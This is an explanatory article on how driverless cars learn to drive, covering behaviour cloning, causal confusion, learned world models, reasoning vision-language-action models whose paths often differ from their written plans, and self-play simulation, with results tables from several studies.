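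DAgger is harder to use on a road, because it requires letting an imperfect system drive into dangerous situations. A safety driver who takes over provides some of the same information, since the recording shows what a person does from a position the system reached. But a good safety driver takes over early, so these recordings contain few of the worst situations.

#### When errors need not grow so fast

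More recent theory is more favourable to behaviour cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the total gap between its performance and the expert's need only grow in proportion to *T*, even without DAgger-style questions to the expert. Their proof assumes that the system is trained with a logarithmic loss like the one above, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the system uses one driving rule throughout the trip, and that the rules it can learn include the expert's own.

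Suppose the system chooses among a million possible driving rules, one of which is the expert's, and has recordings of 100,000 trips. A rule that departs from the expert on more than one trip in 5,000 has at most about a one-in-500-million chance (e^(−20)) of matching every recording, so it is very unlikely that any of the million rules is that bad and still matches them all. This holds for trips of any length, because a longer trip gives a bad rule more chances to differ from the expert. At worst, the chosen rule goes wrong for the whole of one trip in 5,000, or an average of *T*/5,000 wrong steps per trip.

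The older result takes the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues ask how much the system can learn from a given number of complete trips, so the two results don't conflict. Foster and colleagues also tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the gap between the copy and the expert did not grow as tasks got longer.

Driving only partly meets their conditions. Two good drivers may do different things at the same junction, and so may one driver on different days. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary in this way, the total error can still grow with *T*² in the worst case, though more slowly if mistakes are easy to recover from. A human driver may also react to something the car's sensors miss, such as a nod from a pedestrian. In that case, no rule the car could apply to its sensor data would match the driver's.

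The guarantee also covers only trips like the recorded ones. A situation that arises on one trip in a million would probably be missing from the 100,000 recordings. The system could mishandle it every time and still meet the guarantee. The result therefore resolves much of the concern about errors adding up on familiar roads, but not about rare situations.

### Clues that are not causes

A cloned driver can also predict human actions correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light alone. But when it drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A network that can't see the dashboard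 has to learn to use what is on the road instead, such as a pedestrian.

A network trained to imitate drivers can learn to predict the driver's next action from the car's own recent movements instead of from the road. If a car chooses an action five times a second and the driver does something new every 20 seconds, a network that simply repeats the last action is right 99 times out of 100. *ChauffeurNet* describes how a network can learn to stop at a stop sign only when its recent path shows that it is already slowing down. In the recordings, the car is always slowing down by the time it is close to the sign. When the network is driving, nobody has started to slow down, so it drives past. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem".

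De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding a small symbol to the screen of several Atari games to show the player's previous action. In Pong, a network given the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but played worse. In some tasks, networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play as well, and in others they never did.

They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, in which one network received the car's past path and the other didn't.

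| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Human interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied so much between runs that the difference in that row may be due to chance. But in the other results, too, the network that predicted human driving better drove worse.

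More recordings won't fix this fault if the misleading clue is present in all of them. Breaking the link between the clue and the action helps. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past path in half of their training examples, so the network had to rely on other information to stop correctly. They then ran 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and the network behaved correctly in all of them. De Haan and colleagues used a more general method. They trained a network that could drive with any combination of its inputs switched off, then found the right combination by letting the different versions drive or by asking an expert about situations where the versions produced different actions.

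Both methods work best when engineers know which inputs to suspect. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) reports that cloning produced the best results of its time on a new simulated driving test, even in places the system hadn't seen. But it generalised poorly when other road users were moving around, which the paper attributes partly to the lack of a causal model. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still lists similar faults in learned driving systems. A system may detect the object that matters but fail because it pays attention to the wrong part of the scene. The paper mentions this to explain the need for a new testing method, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

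### Escapes that nobody recorded

Careful drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, so recordings of their driving rarely show how to recover from one. The *ChauffeurNet* training data covered about 60 days of continuous driving, or 26 million examples. At 20 miles per hour, that would be about 29,000 miles. Based on Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers on city streets would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. The data contained no real collisions.

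Bansal and colleagues therefore created examples of driving errors. They took recorded paths and shifted the middle of each by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. Some of these altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The researchers kept them and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so that the network could learn to avoid both. In the final version, they also switched off the instruction to copy the human in half of the examples, so the network learned from those using only the penalties and a few related measures.

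They compared several versions in a simulator. All of them stopped at signs and red lights and kept to their lanes, but they performed differently in harder tests, each with 20 variations.

| Version | Recovered after starting off-centre | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | None | About half the time |
| With altered paths | About half the time | About half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | About half the time | About half the time |
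| With copying also switched off in half the examples | Every time | 10% of the time |

When the network was trained only to copy drivers, it never brought the car back to its lane, although it had learned from millions of examples of people staying in theirs. Adding the penalties helped little while the network was still copying the human in every example, which suggests that copying conflicted with avoiding collisions. In two of the 20 tests with a slow car ahead, the final version tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

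Waymo ran these small tests on its own system, and the researchers chose situations that would bring out the differences. They then used the final version in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they still judged it not quite as good as conventional planning software.

### Copying without a goal

Russell argues that missing examples are only part of the problem with imitation. A car that only copies drivers has no goal, so it doesn't know that people would rather not be dead, as he put it in his Carnegie Council interview. It also doesn't understand "the physics of the world", such as the fact that the accelerator makes the car go forward. It therefore has no basis for deciding what to do when something happens that isn't in its data.

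This is why Russell wants cars to look ahead as chess programs do. After a few moves, almost every chess game reaches a position nobody has played before, so a program can't rely on remembered games. He said that Waymo and some other leading groups were already using look-ahead in their cars.

His point about goals applies to the cloning loss. If the network predicts a position half a metre too far to the right, the loss is the same whether there is an empty lane or a cyclist on that side, so the network can't learn from the loss that the error is far worse when a cyclist is there.

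Lu and colleagues tested what happens when a system has a very simple goal. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error using a reward. Their reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and covered no other aspect of good driving. They compared four systems, all trained on the hardest tenth of the data. One was an imitation system trained in a simulator to make its whole path look human, so its training included the results of its own mistakes but no explicit reward for safety.

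| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of runs | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all runs | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest runs, practice in a simulator cut the failures of plain cloning by 27 percent. Adding the reward cut the remaining failures by 38 percent. So accumulated errors and the lack of a goal both seem to cause failures, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

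The reward made much less difference in ordinary driving. Over all the test runs, the combined system failed slightly more often than imitation with practice, though the difference could be due to chance. The system that had only the reward failed most often, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly more than the others. It had no information about how people normally drive. These results support Russell on unusual situations, but they also show how much a system can learn by imitating human drivers.

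Some of the combined system's safety may also have come from driving a shorter distance, since it covered only 88 percent of the distance the human did. A small extra reward for making progress recovered much of the lost distance without adding much danger.

Russell's point about physics applies less strongly to real systems than to one that only copies drivers. In *ChauffeurNet*, the controller accounts for how the car responds to steering and braking, and the network also learns to predict where other road users will go. But the network predicts only what will probably happen next, without comparing the results of several actions.

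### Why a good test score can mislead

The easiest way to test a system trained to imitate drivers is to run it on recordings that weren't used in training and measure how closely its decisions match the human driver's. This is an *open-loop* test, because the system's decisions don't affect its next input. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions change the situations it then has to handle.

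Suppose a system steers two centimetres too far to the left at every step. In an open-loop test, each new picture shows the road from where the human driver was, so the error is never more than two centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and at five steps a second the car is half a metre off course after five seconds.

Open-loop tests can rank systems in the wrong order. On 10,000 recorded examples, the plain cloning version of *ChauffeurNet* made smaller errors than the final version, which drove far better in the simulator. The final version had learned to do some things that the human in the recording didn't, and the test counted every difference as an error. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that systems that rely on misleading clues also do well in open-loop tests but perform poorly once they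 are in control.

A closed-loop test can mislead if its simulator is unrealistic. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the other road users repeated their recorded movements and didn't react to the car, so if it slowed down where the human driver hadn't, the vehicle behind could hit it. The researchers found collisions of this kind in 15 of the 40 failures they examined for the combined system, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation with practice. A real driver would probably have braked in many of these cases, so the test may have made the combined system look worse than it was.

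### Does more data solve the problem?

Companies can record far more driving than these experiments used. More data should make a cloned driver's errors less frequent, and it also includes more of the situations that small datasets lack. A billion miles of human driving on city streets would include nearly 4,000 vehicles in injury crashes, at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, and many more near misses, including drivers who skid, swerve and recover.

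The gain is much smaller for very rare hazards. A hazard that arises once every 100 million miles would appear about ten times in a billion miles of recordings, and in some of those cases the human driver would have responded wrongly. The training software also has to find those examples among billions of ordinary ones.

Some failures remain even with unlimited data. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated robot arms and a program that demonstrates tasks as a human might, with occasional mistakes and recoveries. The program can produce new demonstrations as fast as a network can learn from them. Networks that chose one movement at a time still failed almost completely at two of the tasks. Networks that committed to 25 movements at a time, or half a second of action, did much better. A shortage of examples therefore did not cause the failures, and a change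 in design reduced them.

More data sometimes made performance slightly worse. On one task, a network trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse than one trained on 10,000 from the same source, and the same happened on another task with 30,000 and 10,000. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers made the network four times larger. Park and Levine don't have a firm explanation, but a network that has nearly memorised a small dataset may stay closer to the recorded movements, so its errors have less chance to add up.

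The study tested a robot arm moving blocks, so its numbers may not apply to a car in traffic. But it does show that a larger dataset can't be relied on to remove these failures, and that they can have simple remedies. *ChauffeurNet* already predicted two seconds of driving at a time.

Results from commercial fleets don't show whether a car trained only to imitate drivers can handle new situations either. Waymo's results cover its whole service, which includes remote assistance and, according to Russell, look-ahead planning. Tesla has published no comparable results. Yu and colleagues argue that current systems still falter in rare situations and need an explicit ability to reason.

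A system that copied average drivers perfectly would crash as often as they do, however much data it was trained on. Engineers could leave drunk, speeding and distracted drivers out of the training data, but based on American figures, the system would then be at most about three times safer than the average driver. That is less than the four to five times that surveys in China and South Korea suggest people want, and far less than Russell's figure of ten.

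A car trained to imitate drivers can do somewhat better than they do, because it doesn't get tired and can watch every direction at once. Lapses also differ from driver to driver, so a car that learns the most common action will avoid copying many of them. But it will learn the mistakes that most drivers make. If most drivers in the recordings drove past a line of waiting cars outside a school at 25 miles per hour, the car would learn to do the same.

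## Does a model of the situation do better?

A driverless car can respond sensibly to something new if it has a *situational model*, an internal account of what is present, what each road user is trying to do and what each of the car's possible actions would lead to. Tests in 2026 suggest that training a network on explanations of driving decisions improves its planning in unusual situations. The tests give much less support to having the network write out its reasoning while driving, because current systems often do something different from what they wrote.

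### A pedestrian on a pogo stick

A reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng, the founder of the driverless-car company Drive.AI, whether such cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never encountered one. Ng thought many companies' cars could handle one at a crossing, but said that bouncing in the middle of a highway would be very dangerous. He proposed working with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that the cars were supposed to fit into existing streets without anyone having to train bystanders.

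Neither man explained how a car would decide what to do. Suppose it is going 25 miles per hour when it detects someone on a pogo stick 30 metres ahead, bouncing along the pavement towards the kerb. Its sensors show an upright figure the size and shape of a person, so it should treat the figure as a person even if it has no label for the stick. The person is facing the road and getting closer to it, so they may want to cross. Someone in mid-air can't change direction before landing, and someone balancing on a pole may fall. The car might estimate a 70 percent chance that the person stays on the pavement, a 25 percent chance that they bounce across both lanes and a 5 percent chance that they fall into the near lane.

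The car then compares its possible actions. In the table, the penalty is 1,000 points for hitting the person and 1 point for the delay from braking. Swerving into the oncoming lane carries a 2 percent chance of an equally bad head-on crash, so its penalty is 20 points even if the car misses the person. All these numbers are invented.

| Action | Person stays on pavement (70%) | Bounces across (25%) | Falls into near lane (5%) | Average cost |
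|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Brake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve | 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 265 |

Braking is easily the best choice, since the car can stop gently in about 23 metres. Swerving is little better than driving on, because a person who bounces across may be in the other lane when the car gets there. The estimates don't have to be accurate. Braking remains best as long as the chance of the person entering the road is above 1 in 1,000, so the car's estimate of 30 percent could be almost 300 times too high without changing the decision.

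On a freeway, the same method can favour swerving. If a car going 65 miles per hour first detects the person 50 metres ahead and brakes hard, it will still hit them at about 34 miles per hour. Moving two metres sideways into an empty lane would take about half as much tyre grip as braking that hard. But to swerve safely, the car must correctly predict which way the person will bounce, with less than two seconds before it reaches them.

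This requires a way to compare harms and knowledge about people, falling and braking that carries over from other situations, but not a recording of a pogo stick. Engineers can write that knowledge into separate programs, train a network to predict what happens next, or train one to explain its decisions in words.

### Look-ahead planning

In classical look-ahead planning, one program detects and tracks the objects around the car, and another predicts where each might go. A planner then generates candidate paths, scores them against those predictions and picks the best. The car follows that path for a fraction of a second, then the process repeats with new sensor data.

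In his Carnegie Council interview, Russell took chess programs as his model, and they work in a similar way. A chess program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves, scores the resulting positions and works back to the best first move.

The number of possible sequences grows very fast with each step. Lu and colleagues gave their cloned driver 217 combinations of steering and acceleration, which make 47,089 two-step sequences and about 480 billion five-step ones. A planner can avoid this by comparing a small number of whole paths. To prepare *WOD-E2E*, its dataset of unusual situations, Waymo had a network generate up to 64 paths for each critical moment. Waymo then sorted the paths by decision, such as braking or changing lanes, and usually kept fewer than 12. It did this to give human raters a varied choice, but a planner can narrow its options in the same way.

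Driving also differs from chess in ways that matter for Russell's argument. A chess program has the exact position of every piece and the rules for how each can move, and it can plan for the opponent's most damaging reply. A car that planned for the most damaging move by every pedestrian would never pass one, because anyone on the pavement could jump in front of it. It therefore has to use probabilities for what people will do, which engineers usually get by training a network on recordings. If the recordings show only people walking, the network may predict that someone on a pogo stick will move at a steady walking pace. Look-ahead therefore reduces the need for examples of how to drive in a rare situation, but the car still has to predict how people will behave in it.

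Somebody also has to decide what the scores should be. In the pogo-stick example, the car chooses the right action only if a person's safety counts for far more than a short delay. Waymo's school-bus violations show how a car can detect what is around it and still go wrong by prioritizing the wrong aim.

### Learned world models

A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what will happen next. Engineers train it to predict what a recorded scene will look like a moment later, so the recording provides the right answer and nobody has to label it. If the network also receives the car's action, it can predict a different future for each action the car might take. Some world models generate future camera images, while others predict only the positions of objects. Such a network could in principle predict both the pogo-stick rider's bounce and the fall without anyone writing a program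 for either.

World models have a similar weakness to imitation, because recordings show only the results of what drivers actually did. If no driver in the recordings swerved towards a pedestrian, the network has to predict the pedestrian's response without any examples to learn from.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested one driving world model, Epona, on rare situations. Epona scored 2.74 out of 10 for planning, the lowest of the seven driving systems compared. This is weak evidence against world models in general, because the researchers tested only one and didn't train it on their own recordings. Companies also use world models to generate simulated traffic, which is a different job from choosing the car's path.

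### Models that write out their reasoning

A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* also produces a path for the car to follow. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for driverless cars, claims that its Alpamayo models can reason through rare situations step by step.

NVIDIA described the first of them in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes. For the pogo-stick rider, this might be "slow down, because a person is bouncing towards the kerb". A separate module then produces a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. It starts with random accelerations and curves, *a*, and improves them in ten small steps:

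*a* ← *a* + 0.1 × *v*(*a*, scene, reasoning)

Here *v* is the module's prediction of how to change the path to bring it closer to a good one. To train the module, engineers mix a recorded human path with random noise and have the module predict the direction from the noise back to the human path. So although the model writes out reasons, the part that chooses the path still learns by imitating human drivers.

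The explanations in the training data come partly from people and partly from other AI models. If a labelling model can watch the whole clip, it may attribute the car's braking to something that hadn't happened yet. NVIDIA therefore had the model identify causes from the two seconds before the decision, and use the next six seconds only to determine what the driver did.

NVIDIA found that after learning to copy these explanations, the model could still give causes that weren't in the scene, or drive differently from what it had written. The company therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning, a path that matched the written decision, and safe, smooth driving near the human's path. It reports that this raised the agreement between reasoning and action by 37 percent.

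Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. These are the company's tests of its own product, but the simulation did at least include the effects of the car's own actions on what happened next.

#### Waymo's combination

Waymo uses parts of all three approaches. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Separate software checks each path before the car follows it.

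Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a planner that only avoided obstacles might drive past the flames. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such signals "hints" and says that vision-language models reason well but are too slow, and too poor at judging space, to control the car on their own.

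Other companies rely more heavily on one large network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands, an approach called *end-to-end* driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as examples, and reports that Waymo tried the same tools but found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale of its operations. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The difference between the approaches may also be smaller, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Tesla and Wayve describe their systems much as Waymo describes its own.

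### Doing something other than the stated plan

Wagner and colleagues tested whether reasoning models carry out the actions they write down. They recorded 1,000 rare driving situations over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 kilometres per hour, and published them as the KITScenes LongTail dataset. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed ahead, so it would slow down and steer slightly left, but the path it then produced went straight on at the same speed.

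The researchers used a small language model to identify the steering and acceleration in each written plan, and compared these with the path. They also scored the path from 0 to 10. A crash scores 0, leaving the road without crashing scores 1, and a reasonable path that ignores the route instruction scores up to 4. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7, and driving like the human expert scores up to 10. Rough driving lowers the score by up to 2 points.

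Finally, they took the actions from the written plan and calculated the path that a car would follow if it carried them out.

| Model | Situations in which it did everything it wrote | Score of its own path | Score of its written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
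| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Even the most consistent model carried out its whole plan only half the time. The measure is strict because a plan contains four actions and a single mismatch counts as a failure. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56 percent of its individual actions but followed the whole plan in only 14 percent of situations.

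The written plan scored higher than the model's own path for eight of the ten models. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the gain was no larger than the usual variation between runs. For AutoVLA, the plan was better in 86 percent of the disagreements that were not ties. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models reason adequately about what to do but are bad at turning the decision into a path.

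The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions, and they also drove best. Their written plans may be better than these scores suggest, because reducing a plan to a few standard actions loses detail. Even the human expert's driving scored only 5.93 when the researchers reduced it to the same actions. A path that an Alpamayo model produces directly doesn't lose detail this way.

#### Does the written reasoning affect the driving?

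If the models drove well because of their written reasoning, they should drive worse without it. Wagner and colleagues removed it from four models. OneVL's score fell by 0.06, while the scores of AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models rose by between 0.04 and 0.16. They also made the Alpamayo models' reasoning increasingly random until it was nonsense. The models' paths got worse, but the agreement between their words and actions fell much more.

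The design of the Alpamayo models probably explains this. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the module that produces the path has access to both the written reasoning and everything the vision-language model has stored about the scene, including the images. It can therefore choose a path from the images and ignore the text.

This also weakens Wagner and colleagues' argument that reasoning models cope better with rare situations. They point out that three of the four reasoning models built for driving scored higher than all three systems without reasoning. But if removing the text hardly changes the scores, the advantage probably comes from something other than the reasoning, such as larger networks or more varied training data.

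All the tests were open-loop, so other road users did not react to the car. The researchers compared their score with results from closed-loop simulation and found a correlation of 0.59, so the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in those results.

### Learning from explanations without writing them

Reasoning can still help a network that learns from explanations in training but doesn't write any while driving. Huang and colleagues tested this with their dataset of unusual clips, nuReasoning. They trained several versions of the same network on the same recordings, varying only the explanations it learned from. Some explanations described where things were, some gave the reasons for the driver's decision, and some judged whether other actions would have been safe. AI models drafted the last two kinds, and human experts checked and corrected them.

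| Training | Planning score (out of 100) | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 65.0 | 1.94 m |
| Paths and locations | 70.6 | 1.60 m |
| Paths and reasons for decisions | 70.9 | 1.68 m |
| Paths and all three kinds of explanation | 73.1 | 1.56 m |

None of these versions produced any reasoning while planning, so the explanations must have changed what the network learned. Adding training on judgements about alternative actions to training on the reasons for decisions raised the score from 70.9 to 72.0. This slightly supports Russell's view, because those judgements describe what would follow from actions the driver didn't take.

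The score combines safety with other qualities:

score = *C* × *R* × (0.3*P* + 0.2*S* + 0.5*H*)

*C* falls when the car causes a collision and *R* falls when it leaves the drivable area. *P* measures progress, *S* smoothness and *H* similarity to the human driver. Based on the average values, about half of the improvement from 65.0 to 73.1 came from the safety measures, *C* and *R*, and most of the rest came from driving more like the human.

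Huang and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its reasoning and used it to choose the path. It scored 70.2, slightly below the version that was trained on the same kind of explanation but didn't write out its reasoning, which scored 70.9.

This helps reconcile NVIDIA's results with those of Wagner and colleagues. NVIDIA compared a model trained with reasoning to one trained without, while Wagner and colleagues removed the text from models that had already learned from it. Reasoning could improve the network during training and add little afterwards.

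Written reasoning did not make up for a lack of suitable training examples. Huang and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 without training it on their recordings, and it scored 50.5. UniAD, an older end-to-end system without written reasoning, scored 55.7 after training on them. In Wagner and colleagues' test, where neither system had trained on the new recordings, Alpamayo 1.5 did much better than UniAD.

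Results on Waymo's dataset of unusual situations also show only a small advantage for reasoning. Human raters scored three possible paths for each situation, taking off points for danger, illegality, late reactions and needless braking. A system gets the score of the best-rated path it stays close to, with a minimum of 4. A simple network without written reasoning scored 7.54, and two planners that refine random noise into a path scored 7.72 and 7.78. Three reasoning models scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99. The top one, Poutine, was trained with this score as its reward, which may explain part of its lead.

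### When the prediction is wrong

Small errors in a prediction grow with time. If a car misjudges a pedestrian's speed by one metre per second, its prediction of the pedestrian's position is off by half a metre after half a second and by five metres after five seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. A world model that predicts each moment from its own previous prediction can add a new error at every step, much as a cloned driver does.

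Huang and colleagues found that vision-language models are very bad at predicting where another road user will be over the next five seconds. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a metre on average. Even after training on the dataset, the best model was right 0.2 percent of the time, although it answered 92 percent of multiple-choice questions about motion correctly. Such a model may correctly predict that the pogo-stick rider is likely to cross, but not where. Networks built specifically to predict motion may do better.

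Replanning several times a second limits the damage, because each new plan starts from where people actually are. It also helps to choose actions that work for several predictions, as braking did in the pogo-stick example. Neither measure helps once it is too late for the car to change course, for example when it has swerved into a lane that the person then enters.

A car may also act on a wrong model with high confidence. If it misclassified the pogo-stick rider as a swaying signpost and put the chance of movement at 1 in 10,000, driving on would have an average penalty of only 0.1 points, compared with 1 for braking. Looking further ahead would not help, because the car would have misclassified the rider before it compared the options. Engineers could have the car assume at least a 1 percent chance that something on the pavement will enter the road when its appearance or movement doesn't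 fit the car's predictions. The car should not assume this for everything on the pavement, because it would then brake for every pedestrian it passed.

Waymo's answer is the separate software that checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. It can catch a path that runs into a detected person, whatever reasoning led to it. It is less likely to help if the car has misidentified the person. Waymo says the world decoder, which generates the paths, also produces signals for the check, so an error in the decoder could affect both the path and the check. Waymo gives no figures for how many bad paths the software stops.

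### Time to think

Yu and colleagues consider it a fundamental, unsolved problem that reasoning is slow while driving requires quick decisions. In Huang and colleagues' test, the version that wrote out its reasoning took 1.71 seconds to produce a path, compared with 0.20 seconds for the version that didn't. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 19 metres in 1.71 seconds. In the pogo-stick example, that would leave 11 metres, enough to stop only by braking hard. At 65 miles per hour, the car would cover the entire 50 metres before the model produced a path.

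Those times depend on the model and the computer. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 took only 0.099 seconds in road tests, during which a car at 25 miles per hour travels about one metre. Companies can also use a large model to train a smaller, faster one. Waymo does this for its cars. NVIDIA intends its Alpamayo models mainly for training smaller ones, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*.

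Another solution is to use slow reasoning only where there is time for it. A car can detect a burning vehicle or a closed road from a distance and spend a second or two deciding what to do. When something appears from behind a parked car, "milliseconds really matter", Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, so Waymo leaves such cases to its fast component. This works as long as the situation develops slowly or is familiar, but a strange hazard that appears suddenly gets only the fast response.

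### What gets lost between the parts

Look-ahead planning needs a description of the scene, and that description may leave out important details. If the detection program passes on only the label "pedestrian", a position and a speed, the planner can't account for the fact that the person is bouncing on a pole and may fall. Yu and colleagues list this loss of information among the main weaknesses of systems built from separate programs.

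An end-to-end network avoids the problem because engineers don't decide in advance what to pass on. But they can't easily find out why the car did something, and separate software has no list of objects to check the path against. Waymo tries to get both benefits. The parts of its system pass on a list of objects together with *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns. Engineers train the parts jointly, so the network can learn to include the bounce in the embeddings if that helps the car drive better. Waymo has given no comparison showing how much safer this makes its cars than either alternative.

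In Wagner and colleagues' experiment, passing on only a few standard actions improved most of the weaker systems, because it made them carry out their own plans. But it made the two best systems worse, and it limited even the human expert's driving to a score of 5.93.

### Could imitation produce such a model by itself?

A network trained only to imitate drivers might develop a model of the situation on its own. Drivers brake for children, dogs, cyclists and falling ladders, and a network can predict this braking more easily if it represents what is about to enter the road than if it memorises each case separately. Wagner and colleagues also point out that a network may reason internally in ways that never appear in its text, which would explain why some models drive just as well without the text.

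The results from nuReasoning suggest that a network doesn't learn a complete model of the situation by imitating drivers. Adding explanations to the same recordings raised the planning score by 8 points, so the network had not learned everything useful in the recordings from the drivers' paths alone. The network also started as a general vision-language model, which had already learned about people and objects from other data, so even its score without explanations doesn't show what imitation can achieve from scratch.

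Training a model by imitation can also reward shortcuts that need no understanding of the situation. Wagner and colleagues found that Cosmos-Reason2 and Molmo2-ER often copied the car's past path as its future one, much like the copycat problem in driving models trained to imitate humans. A car that did this would not react to the person on the pogo stick.

Engineers could look for a hidden model of the situation in the network by changing one important detail of a simulated scene at a time. If they put a high fence between the pogo-stick rider and the road, a car that predicts where the rider can go should brake less, while one that has only learned to slow down near strange shapes would brake just as much. Such tests cover only the details engineers think to change, so passing them would not show that the network will respond correctly to a hazard nobody has imagined.

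## Can simulated practice supply the rare cases?

In a simulator, a car can practise situations that are too rare to record or too dangerous to stage, and it can crash without hurting anyone. This works best for hazards engineers already know about. A simulator can turn a few recordings of a hazard into hundreds of examples, but it can't supply a hazard that is missing from both its design and its data. Most published results measure how well the car drives in simulation, not whether it crashes less on real roads.

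### Self-play

In *self-play*, a system practises against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple applied this to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a driving system in it without any recordings of human drivers.

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single neural network drives every road user. The simulator gives the network the lanes, road edges, traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users directly, without producing images. The network doesn't receive the other road users' destinations or driving styles, so it has to handle unexpected behavior. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led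 to less.

A road user earns 1 point for reaching a destination and a little for keeping to its lane. It loses points for leaving the road, running a red light, accelerating harshly or hitting something. The penalty for a collision is *α* + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *α* is a random number between 0 and 3 that differs between road users. The other weights vary too, so some drivers are cautious, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The researchers also programmed up to 5 percent of drivers to occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 percent to brake sharply for no reason.

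Another advantage of self-play, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that the simulated traffic improves along with the car, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder lessons.

The training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, about a billion miles, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics chips. Most of that driving was uneventful, so ordinary examples could have outweighed the rare ones, the problem Liu and Feng describe. The training software therefore discarded about 80 percent of the steps, those whose outcome was close to what the network had predicted. This more than doubled the training speed, and a version trained without discarding steps did worse on one of the driving tests.

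The researchers then ran the system on three public driving tests that it hadn't trained on, each scored on its own scale of 0 to 100.

| Closed-loop test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (long routes with staged hazards) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (short scenes based on recorded traffic) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (short scenes based on recorded traffic) | 99.2 | 94.3 |

In Waymax, the car collided in 0.43 percent of scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for a system trained by behaviour cloning. The researchers reviewed 187 collisions and judged that their car could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

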